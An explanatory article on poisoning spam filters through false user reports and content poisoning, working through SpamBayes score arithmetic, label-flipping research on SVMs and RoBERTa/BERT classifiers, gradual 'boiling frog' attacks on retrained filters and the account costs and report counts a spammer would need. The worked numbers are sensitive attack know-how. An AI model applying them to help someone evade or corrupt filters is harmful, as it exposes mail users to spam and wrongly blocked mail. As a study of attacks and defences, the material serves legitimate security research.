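At Hearn's 2014 price, 1,000 Gmail accounts cost about $100. If each files ten false reports before Google closes it, the watch seller pays one cent per report. To match the 30,000 daily not-spam reports in Zheleva and colleagues' sample with one report per account per day, he would need 30,000 accounts, which would cost $3,000 for Gmail or $300 for Hotmail. If he lost 68% of the Gmail accounts each month, as Thomas and colleagues did, replacing them would cost about $2,000 a month. At the 2026 asking price of $1.37 per account, the original 30,000 accounts would cost about $41,000.

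He must also send real spam to every account, which requires a sending machine and shows the provider exactly what he is advertising.

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, would make false reports much easier to submit. Hearn considered a design in which the user's own mail program decrypts each message, extracts its features and uploads them to a central service, labeled good or bad. The service can't read the mail, so it can't tell whether the features are genuine. A spammer could submit "entirely fictional" reports about messages that never existed, and competitors could file false reports against each other.

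Even when mail is encrypted, a provider that still delivers it can see that a message went from one address to another, and it could reject reports on mail that never arrived. But the watch seller could then send himself a blank message and upload the features of his advertisement. The provider couldn't check whether those features matched the message because it couldn't read it.

Hearn considered two remedies. In the first, special hardware on the user's device would prove to the provider that it had run the correct feature-extracting program. He doubted that this would work well with encrypted mail, because filters depend on keeping some features secret, and users would have to trust a secret program with their decrypted messages. In the second, senders would pay for an identity by giving up some bitcoin to create an anonymous credential. The system would keep a reputation score for each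 credential, based on reports that contained proof of sending. It could slow down mail from a credential with no score until a few volunteers had looked at it.

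## How false labels change what the filter learns

A false report affects a filter only after the filter trains on it. The effect depends on the learning method and, even more, on which messages are falsely labeled. Gmail's classifiers are secret, but SpamBayes, the open-source filter on which Nelson and colleagues tested a dictionary attack, is simple enough to work through with a calculator.

### The arithmetic of a word score

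In symbols, the SpamBayes score of a word w is:

P(w) = [N_S(w) / N_S] / [N_S(w) / N_S + N_H(w) / N_H]

N_S is the number of spam messages in the training data, and N_H is the number of wanted messages, or "ham" in programmers' slang. N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain the word w. Dividing by the totals corrects for a training set that has more of one kind of mail than the other.

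Suppose the training data holds 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 wanted ones. The watch seller's brand name appears in 400 of the spam messages and 4 of the wanted ones, so its score is

(400 / 10,000) / (400 / 10,000 + 4 / 10,000) = 0.99

The watch seller now gets 400 more copies of his advertisement into the training data with the label "not spam". They make up about 2% of the enlarged set. N_H rises to 10,400 and N_H(w) to 404, while the spam counts stay the same:

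(400 / 10,000) / (400 / 10,000 + 404 / 10,400) = 0.51

The brand name used to be almost conclusive evidence of spam, but now it is little evidence either way, even though all 400 correct labels are still in the data.

The watch seller would need only half as many false reports if each one reversed the label of an advertisement the filter had already stored as spam, instead of adding a new example. Reversing 200 of the original 400 labels also brings the score to 0.51, because each reversal removes a correct label and adds a wrong one.

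SpamBayes smooths the scores so that it doesn't draw strong conclusions from rare words:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))]·x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))]·P(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assigned to a word that isn't in the training messages, and s is the weight given to x. With the illustrative values x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that has appeared once, in spam, scores 0.75 instead of 1. Smoothing gives almost no protection against the watch seller, because the brand name appears in 804 messages after his attack and smoothing changes its score too little to show in the first three decimal places.

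### From words to a verdict

SpamBayes scores a whole message by combining the scores of its most significant words with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling independent evidence. It calculates one number, H, which is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and another, S, which is close to 1 when they look like wanted mail. The message's score is (1 + H − S) / 2, which SpamBayes compares with its cut-offs of 0.15 for wanted mail and 0.9 for spam.

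Suppose the advertisement has ten significant words, all with the same counts as the brand name. The formulas then give these results:

| False "not spam" labels | Share of training data | Score of each word | Score of the message | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99 | 1.00 | spam |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.98 | spam |
| 400 | 2.0% | 0.51 | 0.51 | unsure |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.30 | 0.13 | wanted |

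The first 100 false labels produce a good part of the change needed to get the advertisement out of the spam folder, even though it still goes there at that point. The advertisement's combined score can fall to 0.15 even if its individual words score higher, because ten words that are each mildly associated with wanted mail add up to strong evidence that the message is wanted.

The watch seller might not need the last 600 labels if the recipient's mail program leaves "unsure" messages in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues noted that some programs do this and move only definite spam, while others put unsure messages in a separate folder.

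The effect of false labels depends on how many there are compared with the correct labels on messages containing the same word, so their share of the training data is a poor guide to it. Suppose a much larger provider has 10 million messages of each kind, and the brand name again appears in 400 spam and 4 wanted messages. The same 400 false labels now make up 0.002% of the data, a thousandth of their earlier share, but they bring the word's score down to 0.50.

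The scores of common words are harder to shift for the same reason. If "free" appears in 2,000 of the 10,000 spam messages and 500 of the wanted ones, 400 false labels lower its score from 0.80 to only 0.70. A spammer therefore has the most influence over words that hardly anyone else uses, such as his brand name or the address of his shop.

The false reports also slightly affect everyone else's mail. The extra "wanted" messages raise N_H, so a word that isn't in the advertisement appears in a slightly smaller share of the wanted mail. If the word used to appear equally often in spam and wanted mail, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

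### Which false labels move a boundary

Many classifiers learn the weights of all their features together instead of counting each word separately. A linear classifier, the kind that caught most of Gmail's spam in 2016, adds up the weighted features of a message. A positive total means spam and a negative total means wanted mail. With only two features, one could plot the messages as dots on paper, and the decision boundary would be the straight line where the total is zero.

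Research on label flipping, in which an experimenter reverses chosen labels in a dataset, has concentrated on the support vector machine. This is a linear classifier that tries to keep a clear margin between the two categories. During training it pays a penalty for each message that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it:

penalty = max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here f(x) is the message's total, and y is +1 if the label is "spam" and −1 if it is "not spam". Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of the penalties plus a term that keeps the weights small.

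An advertisement with a total of 3, clearly spam by the filter's scoring, incurs no penalty with the correct label and a penalty of 4 with a false one. For a borderline newsletter with a total of 0.2, a false label raises the penalty from 0.8 to 1.2. The false label on the advertisement therefore adds 4 to the sum of penalties, ten times the 0.4 added by the one on the newsletter.

A single false label doesn't necessarily move the boundary far. To fit a false label on a message that closely resembles other spam, the classifier would have to misclassify the correctly labelled spam around it, and the penalties for those errors would be larger than the penalty for ignoring the false label. False labels do more damage when they all shift the boundary in the same direction. The watch seller's labels do this because they are all on the same advertisement.

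Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), compared several ways of choosing which labels to reverse. They trained classifiers on 100 points from each of two artificial patterns, with 20 labels reversed. Reversing the labels nearest the boundary did the least harm, and reversing random labels hardly changed the error rate. Reversing the labels furthest from the boundary did more harm, and reversing labels chosen by an optimisation program did the most. Against classifiers with curved boundaries, the program's choices raised the error rate from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. In one test with a straight boundary, the boundary turned by almost 90 degrees.

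Xiao and colleagues compared the nearest-first strategy to a careless labeller who gets the difficult cases wrong, and the furthest-first strategy to a malicious one who gets the easy cases wrong. The comparison fits email well, because honest users disagree mostly about borderline messages, such as newsletters they once signed up for, and a classifier tolerates errors there. They rarely report an advertisement for counterfeit watches as wanted mail.

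In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) argue that false labels far from the boundary are easy to spot, and that an attacker would do better to target the support vectors, the examples that fix the boundary's position. But their own experiments show that distant flips can also do a lot of harm. When they reversed a quarter of the labels in a set of 2,000 artificial points, choosing points far from the boundary, a support vector machine's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.7%. Their argument about detection is stronger, because a false label stands out when it is surrounded by correct labels of the opposite kind. Relabelling defences also rely on this.

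### The search for the worst flips

To learn how much damage a given number of false labels can do, researchers look for the most harmful set. This is called optimal label flipping. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, set it out as a problem with two levels. In simplified notation:

choose the flips u, with p labels reversed, to maximise (1/n) Σ loss(M_u, x_j, y_j)

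where M_u is the model that training produces from the data after the flips u

The sum runs over n correctly labelled messages that the attacker sets aside to measure the damage. The "loss" is a penalty for wrong answers, like the one above. At the outer level, the attacker picks labels to make the loss as large as possible. At the inner level, the provider trains a model to fit the poisoned data as closely as possible. The attacker can't judge a set of flipped labels by looking at the current filter, because training on them will change the filter.

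Each candidate set of flips therefore needs its own round of training, and there are far too many sets to test them all. Xiao and colleagues tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by checking every combination, of which there are more than 7 × 10^30. They gave up after the program had run for a month on a 12-core computer.

A better algorithm probably wouldn't make the exact search practical. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the apparently easier task of finding the fewest flips that would let some linear classifier fit all the altered labels and misclassify one chosen message. They proved that this task is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof converts a network of points and lines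 into a training set, so that finding the fewest flips is equivalent to finding the smallest set of points that touches every line, a standard hard problem called vertex cover.

An attacker can settle for a good set of flips instead of the best one. Paudice and colleagues used a greedy method that reverses one label, retrains the classifier, measures the error, and restores the label. After doing this for every label, it keeps the most harmful flip and starts again to find the next. To reverse 20 labels out of 100, it trains 1,810 classifiers, while an exhaustive search would need about 5 × 10^20. Because the method never reconsiders a flip, it can miss a group of flips that do little harm separately but a lot together.

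ALFA, a program by Xiao and colleagues, avoids retraining for every candidate set of labels. It looks for a set that the original classifier fits very badly and the new classifier will fit very well. To make the search manageable, it first allows each label to be reversed by any fraction between 0 and 1. It then alternates between two easy steps, training a classifier for the current fractions and finding the most damaging fractions for that classifier. The process usually settles within five to ten rounds, after which ALFA fully reverses the labels with the largest fractions. For 300 examples, this takes about three seconds.

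Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later revised ALFA and compared it with three other approximations in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. One gradually changes the labels in whichever direction increases the error, and another looks for the flips that tilt the boundary most. The third builds clusters of flips that do more damage together. It was often the most harmful, but it took much longer to run.

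### Random flips and chosen flips

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data could subvert a support vector machine. Their method generated many sets of label flips and kept the one that caused the most errors. They also proposed a correction to make the classifier more robust. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the correction helped against random flips, but that ALFA still badly degraded the classifier's performance. Bal and colleagues point out that the correction assumes every label has the same independent chance of being wrong, which isn't true in a deliberate attack.

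The clearest comparison comes from Xiao and colleagues' tests of ALFA on ten real datasets. They counted how many labels they had to reverse before the classifier was wrong half the time, which is no better than chance on their balanced test data. The figures below are averages over the ten datasets, each with 200 training examples.

| Labels reversed | Share needed, straight boundary | Share needed, curved boundary |
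|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary first | 71% | 63% |
| At random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 28% | 17% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27% | 11% |

With a curved boundary, an attacker who picks labels to falsify at random needs more than twice as many as one who uses ALFA. A straight boundary is harder to corrupt, and the simpler furthest-first rule works about as well against it as ALFA does. An attacker could follow that rule without any mathematics by mislabelling the most obvious examples.

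The results behind these averages varied a lot, and some of the classifiers were probably poor to start with. On a dataset about forest types, randomly flipping 2.5% of 100 labels made a curved-boundary classifier no more accurate than guessing, so it can't have been much better beforehand. None of the ten datasets contained email.

The later comparison by Xiao and colleagues is more reliable because they tuned each classifier before attacking it. They used 500 training examples from each of five datasets. With 20% of the labels reversed, the four approximations raised the error to close to 50%, while random flips and the two simple rules hardly reached 30%. Furthest-first worked fairly well against straight boundaries here too, but had little effect on curved ones.

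Paudice and colleagues used three datasets, including Spambase, a collection of real emails described by features such as word frequencies. They trained a linear classifier on 100 examples, reversed 20 of the labels with the greedy method, and repeated this for ten random splits of the data. The average error grew to 4.5 times its original level on Spambase, 2.8 times on a set of breast cancer records, and 6 times on handwritten digits. If a spam filter started with a 10% error rate, a factor of 4.5 would raise it to 45%.

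Researchers designed two attacks to make naive Bayes, a word-counting method closely related to SpamBayes, miss spam without changing how it treats normal mail, which is closer to what a spammer wants. With 20% of the labels corrupted, false negatives rose by about 20% on Spambase and on TREC 2006c, a public collection of emails. On a third collection, TREC 2007, the overall test error rose to nearly 30%. The same attacks also lowered the accuracy of several other methods, including support vector machines and two neural networks. Naive Bayes has a reputation for coping well with noisy data, so these results suggest that a filter can tolerate accidental labeling errors and still be vulnerable to deliberate ones.

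### Newer text classifiers

Most modern text classifiers start from a language model already trained on unlabelled text, so they depend less on any one label. Bal and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on classifying 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative. They reversed the labels on the training reviews that most influenced the model. Its accuracy fell only from 91.1% with clean labels to 90.3% with 10% of them reversed, but it dropped to 86.1% at 25% and 77.2% at 40%.

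RoBERTa withstood false labels far better than the small support vector machines did. Flipping a chosen 10% of its training labels lowered its score by less than one percentage point. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because RoBERTa had a much larger training set.

The model also got worse as training continued. With a quarter of the labels reversed, its accuracy peaked at 88.3% before falling to a final 86.1%. It probably first learned the patterns that most reviews shared, then began to memorise the false labels. Neural networks can do this. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, cites experiments in which networks learned completely random labels without a single training error, then failed on new data.

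An attacker may want to get only one message past the filter, and overall accuracy reveals little about how hard that is. Gupta and colleagues used a program to estimate how many training labels would have to be flipped to misclassify a particular text. For linear classifiers trained on features from BERT, a language model, the estimates averaged about 9% of the training labels on a hate-speech dataset, 16% on film reviews and 21% on tweets. All three figures were higher when the features were simple word counts. These figures are upper limits, because the program finds a set of flips that should work, but a much smaller set may exist. In the case of one handwritten zero, the program found that flipping two training labels could cause it to be classified as a four.

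A few false labels can also corrupt a whole rare category. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a system that identifies vehicles by sound. The attacker relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data, and the system then classified about 96% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attacker had mislabelled roughly one in six of them. As with the brand name in SpamBayes, the attacker had to outweigh only the correct labels on similar examples. The result needs some caution because overall accuracy stayed at exactly 87.6%. Misclassifying nearly all of a 3% category should have lowered it by almost three points, unless the system was already bad at recognising trucks or the test set contained very few.

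The learning method still matters. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), reversing 20% of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a common linear method, by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. Neither that experiment nor the one with trucks used text, and BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than the large language model that Google added to Gmail by the end of 2024.

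### How a real spammer differs

In most of these experiments, the attacker has information that a real spammer would not have. Paudice and colleagues gave their attacker the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and a separate set of correctly labelled examples. They called these assumptions "unrealistic for practical scenarios" but defended them as a way to find the worst case. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also assumed perfect knowledge.

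Knowing the details of the model can greatly reduce the number of labels that need flipping. Gupta and colleagues compared their program, which uses only the fact that the model is linear, with an earlier one that needs the model's details. On film reviews with simple word features, the earlier program proposed about 67 flips on average, or 1% of the labels, while theirs proposed 1,758, or 25%. The small sets changed the model's prediction 61% of the time and the large ones 99% of the time. The advantage wasn't consistent, though, and on some other datasets the earlier program often found no set of labels to flip.

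A spammer also can't choose freely which labels to reverse. The most damaging label to flip might be on a stranger's bank statement, which he can't relabel. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues recognised this limit when they gave collaborative spam filtering as an example of a vulnerable system, in which an attacker with an ordinary account falsifies the labels on her own mail. In their experiments, however, the attacker could reverse any label with equal ease.

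This restriction hurts the spammer less than it might seem. An advertisement in the spam folder is already on the spam side of the boundary, and a blatant one is probably far past it. By marking it as not spam, the watch seller roughly follows the furthest-first rule, which did almost as much damage as ALFA when the boundary was straight.

The watch seller's goal is also easier. Most of the experiments measure how many flipped labels it takes to ruin a classifier for everybody, but he only wants it to accept one advertisement. Even the targeted attack of Gupta and colleagues is harder than his, because they assumed that the target message was not in the training data, so their attacker can only influence how the filter classifies that message through the labels of other examples. The watch seller can put copies of his advertisement into the training data with the label he wants.

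When the training set is large, ruining the whole filter takes far more false labels than getting one advertisement accepted. Xiao and colleagues found that, for classifiers with straight boundaries, the share of labels an attacker had to flip to ruin the classifier stayed roughly constant as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples. If that held at the scale of a large provider, which nobody has shown, the number of false labels needed would grow in proportion to the data. For a filter trained on 100 million messages (an invented figure), 27% would be 27 million false reports, or ten each from 2.7 million accounts. The watch seller might need only a few hundred or a few thousand to get a single new brand name accepted, provided that few honest users had labelled his advertisement and that the filter gave his reports the same weight as theirs.

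## How the effect grows as the filter keeps retraining

Most of the experiments above poisoned a fixed set of examples and trained the classifier once. A mail provider retrains its filter repeatedly, so the watch seller can spread his false reports over many rounds. Each later round starts from a filter that his earlier reports have changed.

### Why filters learn quickly

Taylor and colleagues wrote that the sources and content of a dedicated spam campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, can change every hour. They compared it to a game of moves and counter-moves, and concluded that a filter has to learn online and adapt from relatively few examples. Hearn thought spammers would outpace even a system whose reputation scores settled in three minutes.

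Old data can also make a classifier less accurate. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained classifiers to sort HuffPost headlines into 41 categories. A classifier trained on only the latest month got 59% of world news headlines right, while one trained on the latest twelve months got 26%. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52% to 62%. Spam campaigns presumably go out of date quickly, as world news does, so training on old messages may make a spam filter less accurate too.

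Fast retraining also helps the watch seller, because a filter that can learn about a new campaign from a few honest reports can also be misled by a few false ones. When he sends test copies to his own accounts, he finds out sooner whether his reports are working, and he can stop reporting once the advertisement gets through.

### A reputation score under attack

A simple moving average shows how this works. Suppose a provider scores each sender from 0 to 100 and updates the score with this formula (the numbers are illustrative, not Gmail's):

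R' = 0.9R + 0.1G

Each update sets the new score to R' = 0.9R + 0.1G, where R is the old score and G is the percentage of the latest feedback that is favourable. The watch seller starts with a score of 5, and his false reports keep G at 60. The first update raises his score to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5. Later increases are smaller, because each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between R and G. His score reaches 27.5 after five updates and 40.8 after ten, and first passes 50 at the seventeenth, when it reaches 50.8.

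If the attacker then stops and G returns to 5, the score takes 11 updates to fall below 20. All 28 updates could take 28 days or 28 minutes, depending on how often the provider updates the filter.

The score can approach G but never exceed it. If the watch seller could hold G no higher than 45, the score would never reach 50, no matter how many times the filter retrained.

A provider could make the score respond faster by giving the old score and the new feedback equal weight. The watch seller's score would then pass 50 in three updates and fall below 20 two updates after he stopped. But his first update would raise the score by 27.5 points, which is much easier to notice. With the slower formula, a provider that compares each score only with the previous one never sees a change of more than 5.5 points, although the total rise is almost 46.

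### When the false reports are no longer needed

The example assumes that feedback on the advertisement becomes negative again as soon as the false reports stop. It may not, because by then the advertisement is reaching real inboxes, where many people ignore it, and the filter may treat the lack of a spam report as a sign that the message is legitimate.

Suppose the filter delivers the advertisement to inboxes whenever the score is above 50, and 200 of every 1,000 recipients report it, as in the earlier example. If a recipient who doesn't report it counts a tenth as much as one who does, the 800 who stay silent contribute 80 favourable points out of 280, so G is about 29. The score then drops below 50 at the next update, and the advertisement goes back to the spam folder.

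If a silence counts as much as a report, G is 80. The score then keeps rising after the watch seller has stopped, because recipients who ignore the advertisement have the same effect as the false reports he was paying for. In this example, the tipping point comes when a silence counts for a quarter of a report, but it also depends on how many recipients report the advertisement. If only 50 of the 1,000 do, G is about 66 even when a silence counts for a tenth of a report, and the advertisement stays in the inbox.

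The filter's own verdicts reinforce the change. They count against the sender while the advertisement goes to the spam folder, but in the sender's favour once the filter accepts it. Honest users can break this loop if enough of them complain and their reports carry more weight than the automatic verdicts, as they did in Gmail's early system. Taylor and colleagues gave no measurements of how often unreported spam stayed in inboxes this way.

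### The boiling frog

Researchers have tested gradual poisoning most directly on systems that detect unusual network traffic. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector learned the normal pattern from a week of traffic, measured every five minutes, and flagged later traffic that didn't fit.

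The attacker in this study controls one site and wants to flood a route with traffic without setting off the detector. During the week before the attack, he adds varying amounts of junk traffic along that route so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Raising traffic on the route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and raising traffic by 10% increased the miss rate to 24%.

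The researchers called their slower method "Boiling Frog", after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. The attacker starts with a little junk traffic and adds more each week, while the detector keeps retraining on the resulting traffic. With growth of 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared attacks that increased junk traffic by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% each week. The two faster rates greatly increased missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to get the same result but were harder to notice. He also tested Antidote, a detector designed to resist poisoning. It performed about as well as the original detector on clean data. With 10% junk traffic, it became only slightly worse, while the original deteriorated badly.

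These detectors learn from unlabelled traffic, so the attack is closer to content poisoning than to false reporting. Attackers can exploit repeated retraining in spam filters the same way, with each round making the next step look less unusual. This doesn't work on every system. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes tests on neural networks that detect faults and attacks in industrial control systems. The researchers retrained the networks after every round of poisoning, adding the new data to the old, and found them robust.

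### Attacks on a stream of labels

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied false labels in a model that updates continuously. Their attacker wants the model to learn a false rule but pays a cost for altering labels. For a simple linear model that learns from very large batches, they derived where it ends up:

d = 1 / (1 + C)

The variable d measures how far the model has moved from the true rule (d = 0) towards the attacker's rule (d = 1), and C is the penalty for altering labels. A low C means a strong attack. If the attacker wants to reverse every answer, the model's accuracy stays perfect until d reaches 0.5 and then drops to zero. This happens because the attack steadily shrinks the weighted total that the classifier calculates for each example, but an answer changes only when its total crosses zero.

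The researchers found similarly sharp drops when they attacked four image classifiers on pictures of the digits 1 and 7 or of cats and dogs. A provider that tracks only accuracy could therefore miss most of the build-up. The watch seller's advertisement similarly stays in the spam folder while his score climbs, then moves to the inbox all at once.

Small batches made the attack stronger when the attacker had to alter every label in a batch by the same amount, but batch size made no difference when he could choose each alteration separately. In the first case, with C = 1, the average model moved 0.75 of the way to the attacker's rule when it learned from one example at a time, 0.55 with batches of ten, and 0.5 with very large batches. A spammer decides on each report separately, so this result is weak evidence that continuous retraining is more dangerous for spam filters.

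Honest labels limit the damage. If the attacker can alter only a tenth of the labels in large batches, his costs are in effect ten times higher, so with C = 1 the model moves only 0.09 of the way instead of 0.5. The study included no defences, which might have reduced the damage further.

The effect of poisoning also depends on when it happens. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacked linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples, including emails from Spambase. When the attacker cared only about the final classifier, the best time to attack was near the end of the stream if every example had equal influence, and at the beginning if influence shrank rapidly from one example to the next. Early attacks also generally worked better when the attacker wanted errors throughout the stream, because they affected every later version of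 the classifier.

The first case most closely matches a spammer with one advertisement to send. A filter that keeps learning at a steady rate gradually overwrites what it learned earlier, so his false reports work best if he files them shortly before the main mailing.

In these experiments, flipping labels did less damage than the best attacks, which altered the content of the examples and left the labels unchanged. Wang and Chaudhuri gave their attacker complete knowledge of the stream, including future examples, but this isn't essential. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, produced nearly optimal attacks without any knowledge of future examples. In Margiotta and colleagues' tests, an attacker who planned only one step ahead did almost as well as one who knew the whole future.

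False labels can also reduce a model's performance on a task it was trained on much earlier. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, trained neural networks on five tasks in succession and tried to reduce their accuracy on the first. They left the first task's training data unchanged and added mislabelled examples of that task to the data for the fourth and fifth tasks, where they made up only 1% of the data. On rotated handwritten digits, accuracy on the first task fell from 93% to 50%. When each task was to tell two digits apart, it fell from 87% to 23%. Accuracy on the other tasks mostly changed little, so the average across all five would have understated the damage to the first.

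The attack only reduced accuracy on photographs of animals and vehicles from 78% to 77%. The original training data was also unavailable, so the networks were trained on imitations of it, which made forgetting more likely. A mail provider that keeps old spam can retrain its filter on the original messages.

### A flood or a slow campaign

The reputation formula can also be used to compare a short flood of false reports with a slower campaign. Suppose that each update includes 1,000 other pieces of feedback on the watch seller, from honest users and from the filter itself, and that 50 of them are favourable. If every piece of feedback has equal weight, he needs these numbers of false reports to get from 5 to above 50:

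| Favourable feedback (G) | False reports per update | Updates needed | Total false reports | Largest rise in one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 980 | 30 | 29,400 | 4.7 points |
| 60% | 1,375 | 17 | 23,375 | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 2,800 | 10 | 28,000 | 7.0 points |
| 90% | 8,500 | 8 | 68,000 | 8.5 points |

The flood in the last row takes less than half as many updates as the campaign at 60% but almost three times as many reports. If each account files one report per update, the flood also needs 8,500 accounts, compared with 1,375 for the campaign at 60%. The slowest campaign needs the fewest accounts, but it doesn't need the fewest reports, because the score moves slowly over many updates as it approaches its limit.

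A slow campaign has its own drawbacks. The accounts have to stay open until the end, which is difficult if the provider updates scores daily and closes many fraudulent accounts within a month. The watch seller must also keep sending real spam to them. Spreading out the false reports doesn't fully hide them either. At 980 per update, he still supplies about half of all the feedback on his own mail. The reports might go unnoticed in the provider's daily totals, but they would be visible in a table of feedback on his domain.

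Some systems look for unusual examples before they retrain. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a malware classifier with a second program that picks out the new files least like the old ones. Human analysts inspect a limited number of these, 500 in most of the experiments, and the classifier then trains on them. The attacker can't supply wrong labels, so he submits harmless programs containing a pattern that he will later add to his malware. The harmless programs have to look unusual enough to enter the training data, but the malware must then look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. The researchers found that some attacks that worked on the classifier did not work well on the second program.

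### How the effect fades

In the reputation example, a flood of false reports affects the score for about as long as a slow campaign does, because the formula keeps only the current score and not how the sender got it. Once honest feedback returns, the excess halves about every seven updates. A spammer who wants to stay in the inbox therefore has to keep sending false reports, unless recipients who don't report his mail keep his score high.

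False labels continue to affect a filter for as long as they stay in its training set. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 400 false labels lowered the score of the watch seller's brand name from 0.99 to 0.51. A score of 0.80 was enough to send his ten-word advertisement to the spam folder. If the provider keeps all its data, honest users would have to file about 1,370 new spam reports on the advertisement to raise the score to that level, more than three for each false label. If the provider can identify the 400 false labels, it can restore the old score at once by deleting them and retraining.

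Deleting every label beyond a certain age is simpler, since the provider doesn't need to know which labels are false, but it also removes old honest labels. Once the advertisement is in the spam folder, honest users seldom see it and have little reason to label it again. Their old reports are deleted and not replaced, while the watch seller keeps supplying new false ones.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much expiry can help an attacker. They studied a detector that averages its training examples and flags anything beyond a fixed distance from the average. The attacker keeps adding examples just inside that limit, and each one pulls the average a little further towards the thing he wants the detector to accept. If the detector starts with n examples and never forgets any, moving the average by D times the fixed distance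 takes at least this many added examples:

n × (e^D − 1)

If the detector keeps only n examples and replaces an old one whenever a new one arrives, the attacker may need only n × D. With n = 1,000 and D = 5, that is 5,000 instead of about 147,000. One of the replacement rules analysed has the same form as the reputation formula and, with n = 10, gives the same weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

These figures are for an attacker who supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov showed that limiting the attacker's share, or stopping updates when false alarms become too frequent, makes the attack much harder. Never discarding old data also makes the detector safer from this attack, but the detector gradually loses its ability to adjust to real changes.

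Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream as a compromise, so that no small group of examples has too much influence, but they left testing this to future work. Wang and Feizi developed a similar idea with a mathematical guarantee. They trained a separate classifier on each month of headlines and let the latest 24 vote. An attack that lasts five months can corrupt at most five of those classifiers, however many false examples it includes. If 18 of the 24 would have voted "spam" and six "wanted", five corrupted votes could only narrow the vote to 13 against 11, and the result would still be "spam".

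In a test on 71 months of headlines, the guarantee covered a sizable share of the classifiers' answers against attacks lasting as long as six to nine months. It assumes the attacker can't backdate his examples, which is reasonable for email because the provider records when each report arrives. A slow enough campaign can still corrupt a majority of the classifiers.

The vote would also slow the filter's response to new spam. If a provider used 24 hourly classifiers instead of monthly ones, 13 of them would have to learn that a new campaign was spam before the filter blocked it. That would take at least 13 hours, and the spammers might have changed the campaign a dozen times by then.

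## How attackers get wanted mail treated as spam

An attacker may also want the filter to block wanted mail. The target might be one sender, such as a competitor or a political opponent. Or the attacker might want the filter to make so many mistakes that users switch it off, letting all spam through.

An attacker can file false spam reports on the victim's real mail. He can also use content poisoning, which means sending spam that contains words from the victim's mail, so that the filter learns from correct labels to treat those words as a sign of spam.

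Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the early attempts at content poisoning. In one of these, from 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. At 67%, a third of the messages in the spam folder are wanted mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". In 2008, Nelson and colleagues published their much stronger attack on SpamBayes.

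### A dictionary in every message

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that filters everyone's mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps once a week. Their attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers, the technical lines that record where it came from. He doesn't need an account at the organisation. If the filter trains on all incoming mail, his messages become part of the training data. If staff label that data by hand, they correctly mark his messages as spam.

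The researchers took their mail from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 wanted emails based on the archives of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In the main experiment, they trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on wanted mail that was not in the training set.

One study compared three versions of the attack. In theory, the strongest version puts every possible word in each attack message. Adding a word never changes the scores of other words, so the attacker loses nothing by adding more. Of the two realistic versions, one used an English dictionary and the other used the 90,000 most common words in Usenet newsgroups, an early kind of internet forum. The Usenet version did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real email. With 101 of these messages in the training data, about 1% of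 the total, the filter misclassified 36% of wanted mail.

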